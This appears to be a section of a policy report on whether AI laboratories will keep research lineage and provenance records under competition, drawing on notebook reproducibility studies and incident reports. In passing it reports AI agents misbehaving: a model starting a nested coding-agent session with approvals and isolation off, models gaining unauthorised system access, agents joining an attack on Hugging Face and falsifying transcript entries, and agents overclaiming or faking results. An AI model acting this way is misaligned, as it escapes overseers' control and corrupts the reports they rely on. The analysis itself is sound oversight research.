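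People and agents may both try to get around a block. A researcher with a deadline may give an agent wider permissions than it needs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a low-severity case in which a model, in order to use a command-line tool, started a second session of OpenAI's coding agent inside its own. The second session ran with a setting that turns off approvals and isolation. A recorder attached only to the first session would probably log the launch but miss what the second session did.

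### How well people keep records

Published computational notebooks, which combine code, its output and notes, give some idea of how well people record their work. Brueckner and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Samuel and Mietchen tested 10,388 biomedical notebooks whose declared software they could install. Of these, 1,203 ran without an error, and 879, or about 8 percent of those tested, reproduced the original result. Missing or unusable software libraries were the most common cause of failure.

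Among the notebooks that ran, 73 percent gave the original result. The main problem was therefore an incomplete record of what the code needed, which prevented anyone from checking the result. These figures are better evidence about rerunning work than about tracing it, because a laboratory may know exactly which notebooks used a faulty script and still be unable to run them again. A laboratory should have more success than Samuel and Mietchen if it reruns its notebooks within weeks, while the original machines and software are still in place.

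*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) cites similar findings from other fields. Of 204 randomly sampled papers in the journal *Science*, researchers obtained the data and code for 44 percent and reproduced the findings of 26 percent. Only 12 percent of the scripts in the R programming language on Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, ran without errors.

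Electronic laboratory notebooks are supposed to prevent such losses by keeping files, measurements and notes in one database. According to user studies that Penkov and Shen cite, the main barriers to adoption are licensing costs, usability and access from different devices. A large AI company can afford the licences, but its researchers may still avoid software that is awkward to use.

Adopting a notebook does not guarantee a complete record either. Penkov and Shen audited one that a materials laboratory used from March to October 2026. Seven people and several language-model clients made 7,710 entries and changes in 24 projects. The clients made 2,043 of these (26 percent), including 269 in a single import of old results.

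The notebook arranged samples, processing steps and files in a tree, which preserved the link between a sample and its measurement files. It stored numbers in a separate table that had no field for the source file. Penkov and Shen traced six studies recorded by hand and found 26 stored numbers, none linked to a file. They compared each number with what the notebook's file-reading software extracted from the attached files. Thirteen matched, four differed, and the software could not extract the relevant quantity for the other nine.

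One study gave a coating's hardness as 14.1 gigapascals, but the software read 8.97 from the stored file. The database could not show whether someone had changed the file, updated the software or selected different measurements. Another study listed a coating's thickness as 319.4 metres, presumably because someone had chosen the wrong unit.

People can easily ignore an optional feature that makes no visible difference to them. The notebook already had a function for importing numbers from files, but people had typed even the 13 correct numbers by hand. They lost little by typing them, because the import function did not save a link to the file at the time.

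The six studies are too few to show how often laboratories make such mistakes, and the researchers did not choose them at random. The missing field is stronger evidence, because it affected all 674 numbers in the projects they examined. If one measurement file had turned out to be corrupt, the laboratory would have had to suspect every number stored for that sample.

### What agents and software can take over

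Agents can write much of the record. In the same notebook, their entries were typically one or two seconds apart, compared with 9 to 23 seconds for people. Penkov and Shen also traced two studies that agents had recorded. For every number reported, the agents had written down the source file, the job and the analysis they had accepted. All the numbers that the researchers spot-checked matched the files.

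However, the agents put this information in free text and left the results out of the table of numbers. One study had 14 inputs in the table but no results, and the other had 397 attached files but no numbers in the table. A person could follow these notes, but a program searching the database for links would have found none.

Penkov and Shen then redesigned the notebook so that agents could attach a structured record to each number, giving its source file and the version of the software that read the file. The agents' tool instructions included a direction to use these fields. In two new studies, agents stored 46 numbers, all with working links. A script that did not use the notebook's software closely reproduced 44 of the numbers.

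The test was easier than ordinary research. The agents worked in empty notebooks, with prepared files, written instructions and a rule against typing in numbers themselves. Outside the test, the notebook accepts a number without a source and labels it "Unknown", so the share of these entries would show how consistently agents record sources. A number can also be linked only to a source file in the same project and on the same branch of the project's tree. These links therefore cannot show that one project relied on another's data, which is how a fault in a shared scoring script would spread.

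Whether agents keep good records depends partly on the platform they run on. In Brueckner and colleagues' comparison of K-Dense BYOK with two other research platforms, only K-Dense BYOK's deliverables recorded the software used in the analysis, although one of the other platforms ran the same model. The agent wrote these records as ordinary files, so readers have to trust that it got them right. In the researchers' earlier benchmark of nine models, judges found overclaiming in 31.4 percent of assessments, which is a good reason to prefer records made by software that observes the agent.

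Recording provenance by observing software saves researchers time but creates work for engineers. Auge and colleagues point out that most systems already log their inputs, commands and software versions, each in its own format. To combine these logs into continuous lineage, engineers have to write a separate conversion for each system and update it when the system changes. Even in the redesigned notebook, seven of the 27 public file readers did not yet report a version number.

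Even a simple record is hard to keep complete. Anthropic reports the share of its code that Claude writes, but acknowledges in a footnote that its system for attributing code has gaps. Attribution only requires linking each line to its writer, while discarding work also requires a list of what the writer read.

### The case that competition will erode the records

The time spent on recording each day matters more when laboratories are racing. If recording slows research by 3 percent, a laboratory loses about 11 days of work a year. A rival that keeps no such records gains those days every year until it has a serious fault. Even then, the rival may not spend as long on repairs as a full correction would take, because it can unknowingly leave contaminated work in place.

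Keeping records also takes time from the people who are hardest to spare. Human code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company says its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. When reviewers are the bottleneck, an hour spent checking declarations costs an hour's wages and also delays finished code. Automated checks would take less of reviewers' time, but someone would have to check that they work.

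Laboratories have already weakened some safety commitments under competitive pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. This is only indirect evidence about lineage, because a pause could lose a company its market position, whereas recording lineage reduces its output by a small share. But both commitments are hard to sustain if rivals do not share them. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so verifiably. A laboratory cannot easily verify its rivals' internal record-keeping either.

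Records can also lapse without anyone deciding to drop them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, disabled safety filters on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. It also stopped the logging of flagged conversations, so the only way to find them afterwards was to search the raw transcripts. Competition may have had nothing to do with it. A log that nobody uses in their daily work can be missing for months before anyone notices.

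Logs are useful only if someone reads them. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic said that it and its testing partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Staff who rarely look at a log are also unlikely to notice what is missing from it.

A laboratory may also see detailed records as a liability. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar objected that outsiders could not test the company's claims about its safeguards while it withheld the logs. Such objections could lead a company to keep better records or fewer records.

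Privacy is another reason to delete data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company does not keep eligible customers' prompts or the models' replies when they use this service. A research group that uses it has to save its own transcripts, because OpenAI will have no copy to provide after a fault.

### The case that laboratories will keep the records

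The best reason to expect laboratories to keep detailed records is that they use many of them for other purposes. Researchers need transcripts to find out why an agent failed, and can use them to train later models. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The company needed records of the original sessions when it designed new tests based on these failures. It needed them again when it replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, to see whether a new monitoring system would catch the problems.

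Records are also essential for investigating incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts. From these, it established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

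Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and used about $400,000 worth of model access. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Better-organised records might have reduced this work, so the cost of an investigation gives laboratories a reason to improve their records as well as keep them.

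The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. A company that expects an outside investigation also has a reason to keep transcripts that investigators can use.

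Laboratories have also accepted some delay after a serious incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring even though its new controls would slow training. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, the company stops the process concerned. This example does not show whether a laboratory will still accept the delay after a year without an incident.

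Some rollback technology will improve whether or not laboratories value lineage, because it has other uses. For example, DeltaBox's fast checkpoints are useful for tree search and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

Detailed provenance records might save more time than they take to keep. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that research agents should produce a graph linking each claim to the evidence for and against it. They call such graphs a "cost control mechanism", because checking a report without one can take almost as long as doing the research.

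Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system that carries out experiments and writes papers. One of its papers claimed to have made training more efficient, although the method used 23 percent more computation. Independent evaluators spent hours reading the code and logs to work out what had happened. Rasheed and colleagues argue that ordinary logs show what the system ran, but not why it treated higher accuracy as greater efficiency. A graph linking the claim to the computation measurements would have exposed the contradiction.

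They give a similar answer to the objection that checking during the work causes delay. In their view, a short delay at that stage prevents much longer debugging later. This is plausible for a serious error, but most claims will not contain one, and checking delays the work on all of them.

Rasheed and colleagues rely on arguments and other people's results and do not measure the savings themselves. They cite HyProv, among other systems, as evidence of low overhead, but HyProv does not have to find out what an agent read. They do propose a suitable measure, the average time an expert needs to verify a claim. If a graph cut that time from 30 minutes to ten for 100 claims a day, it would save about 33 hours of expert time daily. A laboratory could test this on a sample of claims before deciding how much lineage to record.

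### Raw logs compared with complete lineage

Both cases are partly right, because they apply to different records. Raw logs have many uses, so laboratories are likely to keep them. Complete lists of reads, old versions that the laboratory can restore, and rehearsed discards mainly help with rollback, so they are more likely to lapse.

| Record | Main uses apart from rollback | Likely outcome under pressure |
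|---|---|---|
| Commits | Everyday software development | Laboratories keep them |
| Transcripts and tool-call logs | Debugging, monitoring, training, incident investigations | Laboratories keep most of them, with gaps |
| Checkpoints of agents at work | Search, reinforcement learning | Laboratories make them but soon delete them |
| File versions from earlier weeks | Occasional comparisons | Laboratories shorten the time they keep them |
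| Complete reads across sessions | Avoiding unnecessary reruns, flagging outdated results | Coverage falls as tools change |
| Rehearsed discards | Almost none | Laboratories postpone them |

In the Hugging Face investigation, METR estimates that its data covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board. Some transcripts ended early, and others had gaps because the agents' software environments had restarted. More than 7 percent of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot.

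This was enough to reconstruct the main events, but it would not have been enough for a reliable discard. If a lineage record captured 90 percent of links, with the gaps falling at random, a chain of five links would be complete only 59 percent of the time. An investigator can often infer a missing event from the events around it, but a search program cannot.

The messages also survived partly by luck, because the agents had left them on a server meant for supplying software packages, not for storing conversations. Agents had used an earlier message board on the same service, but on 6 July OpenAI responded to a security problem by switching to a new copy of the server, which erased the old messages. The switch was a reasonable repair, but a lineage system would have needed those messages.

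The failure on Anthropic's feedback platforms was similar. The raw transcripts survived, but the list of flagged conversations that would have made them searchable was lost. A laboratory could likewise keep terabytes of logs but lose its lineage, and would then have to reconstruct the missing links during a discard, when its staff have the least time.

The graphs that Rasheed and colleagues propose would only partly solve this problem, even if they were worth producing, because they record the support for each claim and could omit other influences on the work.

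The division is not absolute. DVC's dependency lists also avoid reruns, K-Dense BYOK's fingerprints also flag outdated figures, and OpenAI's replays needed a way to recreate earlier environments. But these uses require only part of the record. OpenAI, for example, replayed a small set of cases it already knew were interesting, whereas a discard may depend on any of the 30,000 sessions in the running example.

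Lineage records are more likely to last if a laboratory uses them every day. For instance, it could refuse to accept a result into a shared folder unless the record lists the result's inputs. A gap would then delay someone's work and give that person a reason to report it. Penkov and Shen's notebook takes a less strict approach: it can automatically re-extract stored numbers from their source files and flag any that have changed, so researchers get some benefit from the links before anything goes wrong.

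Such a rule also makes the burden of record-keeping more visible. If the recorder often fails, researchers will ask for exemptions, and a laboratory close to a release will be tempted to grant them. Each exemption should have an expiry date and appear in the record as a gap. Otherwise, someone later deciding what to discard could mistake an unrecorded input for the absence of one.

Because of competition, laboratories will probably keep plenty of raw logs but incomplete lineage, unless they use lineage daily or an outside party requires it. The evidence is mostly indirect, since very little comes from laboratories that have tried to maintain complete lineage.

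### Legal duties and published practice

A legal duty could keep laboratories maintaining records they rarely use, because every laboratory under the same law would bear the cost. The measures to check for such a duty include Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act and the White House accord of September 2026. They need checking because rules for advanced AI can impose serious duties on a company without requiring it to trace its internal research.

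Whether a measure requires lineage depends on several details of its text:

- whether it covers internal research, or only models that a company releases
- whether it requires a record of what each artifact was made from, or only safety plans, logs or incident reports
- how long the company has to keep the records and the old versions
- whether anyone checks the records and can impose a penalty.

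The first of these can exclude a lot of research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act. Its processes for assessing and mitigating risk apply to models that OpenAI has released, and "in some cases" to internal use, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. This is OpenAI's own description, and a regulator might read the laws more broadly. An ordinary bug in an internal scoring script would probably fall outside those processes.

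A duty to keep logs would also be inadequate if it did not cover reads. An outside auditor who checks only that a company has a policy on records will not discover that 5 percent of the links are missing, but one who asks the company to rehearse a discard might.

Laboratories have published more about how they monitor agents than about how they trace and discard research. Much of what outsiders know comes from voluntary arrangements with the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. They could redact any of it and could leave the exercise without METR announcing it. METR therefore learned more than it could publish, and the report does not fully describe any company's practice.

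Anthropic also publishes a regular risk report. The August 2026 edition has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A rud.is blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions an appendix on monitoring and a decision about data retention. Anyone judging the company's records should start with the report and check how it treats research artifacts, since a policy on retaining conversations may not apply to code or datasets.

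Some relevant records are also outside the companies' control. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company was analysing its own incidents in depth, along with one the UK AI Security Institute had reported from its tests of Claude Mythos 5. According to rud.is, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the institute's test when it published the August report. A laboratory that relies on outside testers should agree in advance who will keep the records and how soon it can obtain them.

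Leading laboratories do not appear to have made public what share of reads they record, how long they keep old versions of research files, or whether they have ever rehearsed a discard. Claims that laboratories already have good lineage records, or that they have given up on keeping them, therefore go beyond the public evidence.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Someone with access to a laboratory could test both predictions by following a few measures over time.

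| Measure | Suggests that records are eroding | Suggests that records are lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared results with complete recorded inputs | The share falls as agents produce more | The share stays level or rises |
| New tools and services | Teams use them for weeks before anyone adds recording | Recording works from the first day |
| Retention of old versions | The laboratory shortens it after a quiet period | It continues to match the retention of lineage records |
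| Exemptions before a release | They become common and stay in force | They are rare and expire |
| Rehearsed discards | The laboratory postpones them when people are busy | It holds them on schedule and repairs the gaps |

The number of stored transcripts should not count as evidence for either side, because it will rise as laboratories run more agents, even if the links between sessions get worse.

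Outsiders will have to judge laboratories' records by what the laboratories do after a fault. If a company says that it restored everything to an earlier date, or retrained a model because it could not identify the affected data, its records were probably not good enough to let it discard only what was affected. If it can list what it removed, explain why it kept the rest and let an independent investigator test a sample, it has kept good records through at least one period of competition. One such case would not show that other laboratories keep equally good records, but it would show that a laboratory can do so while continuing to compete.
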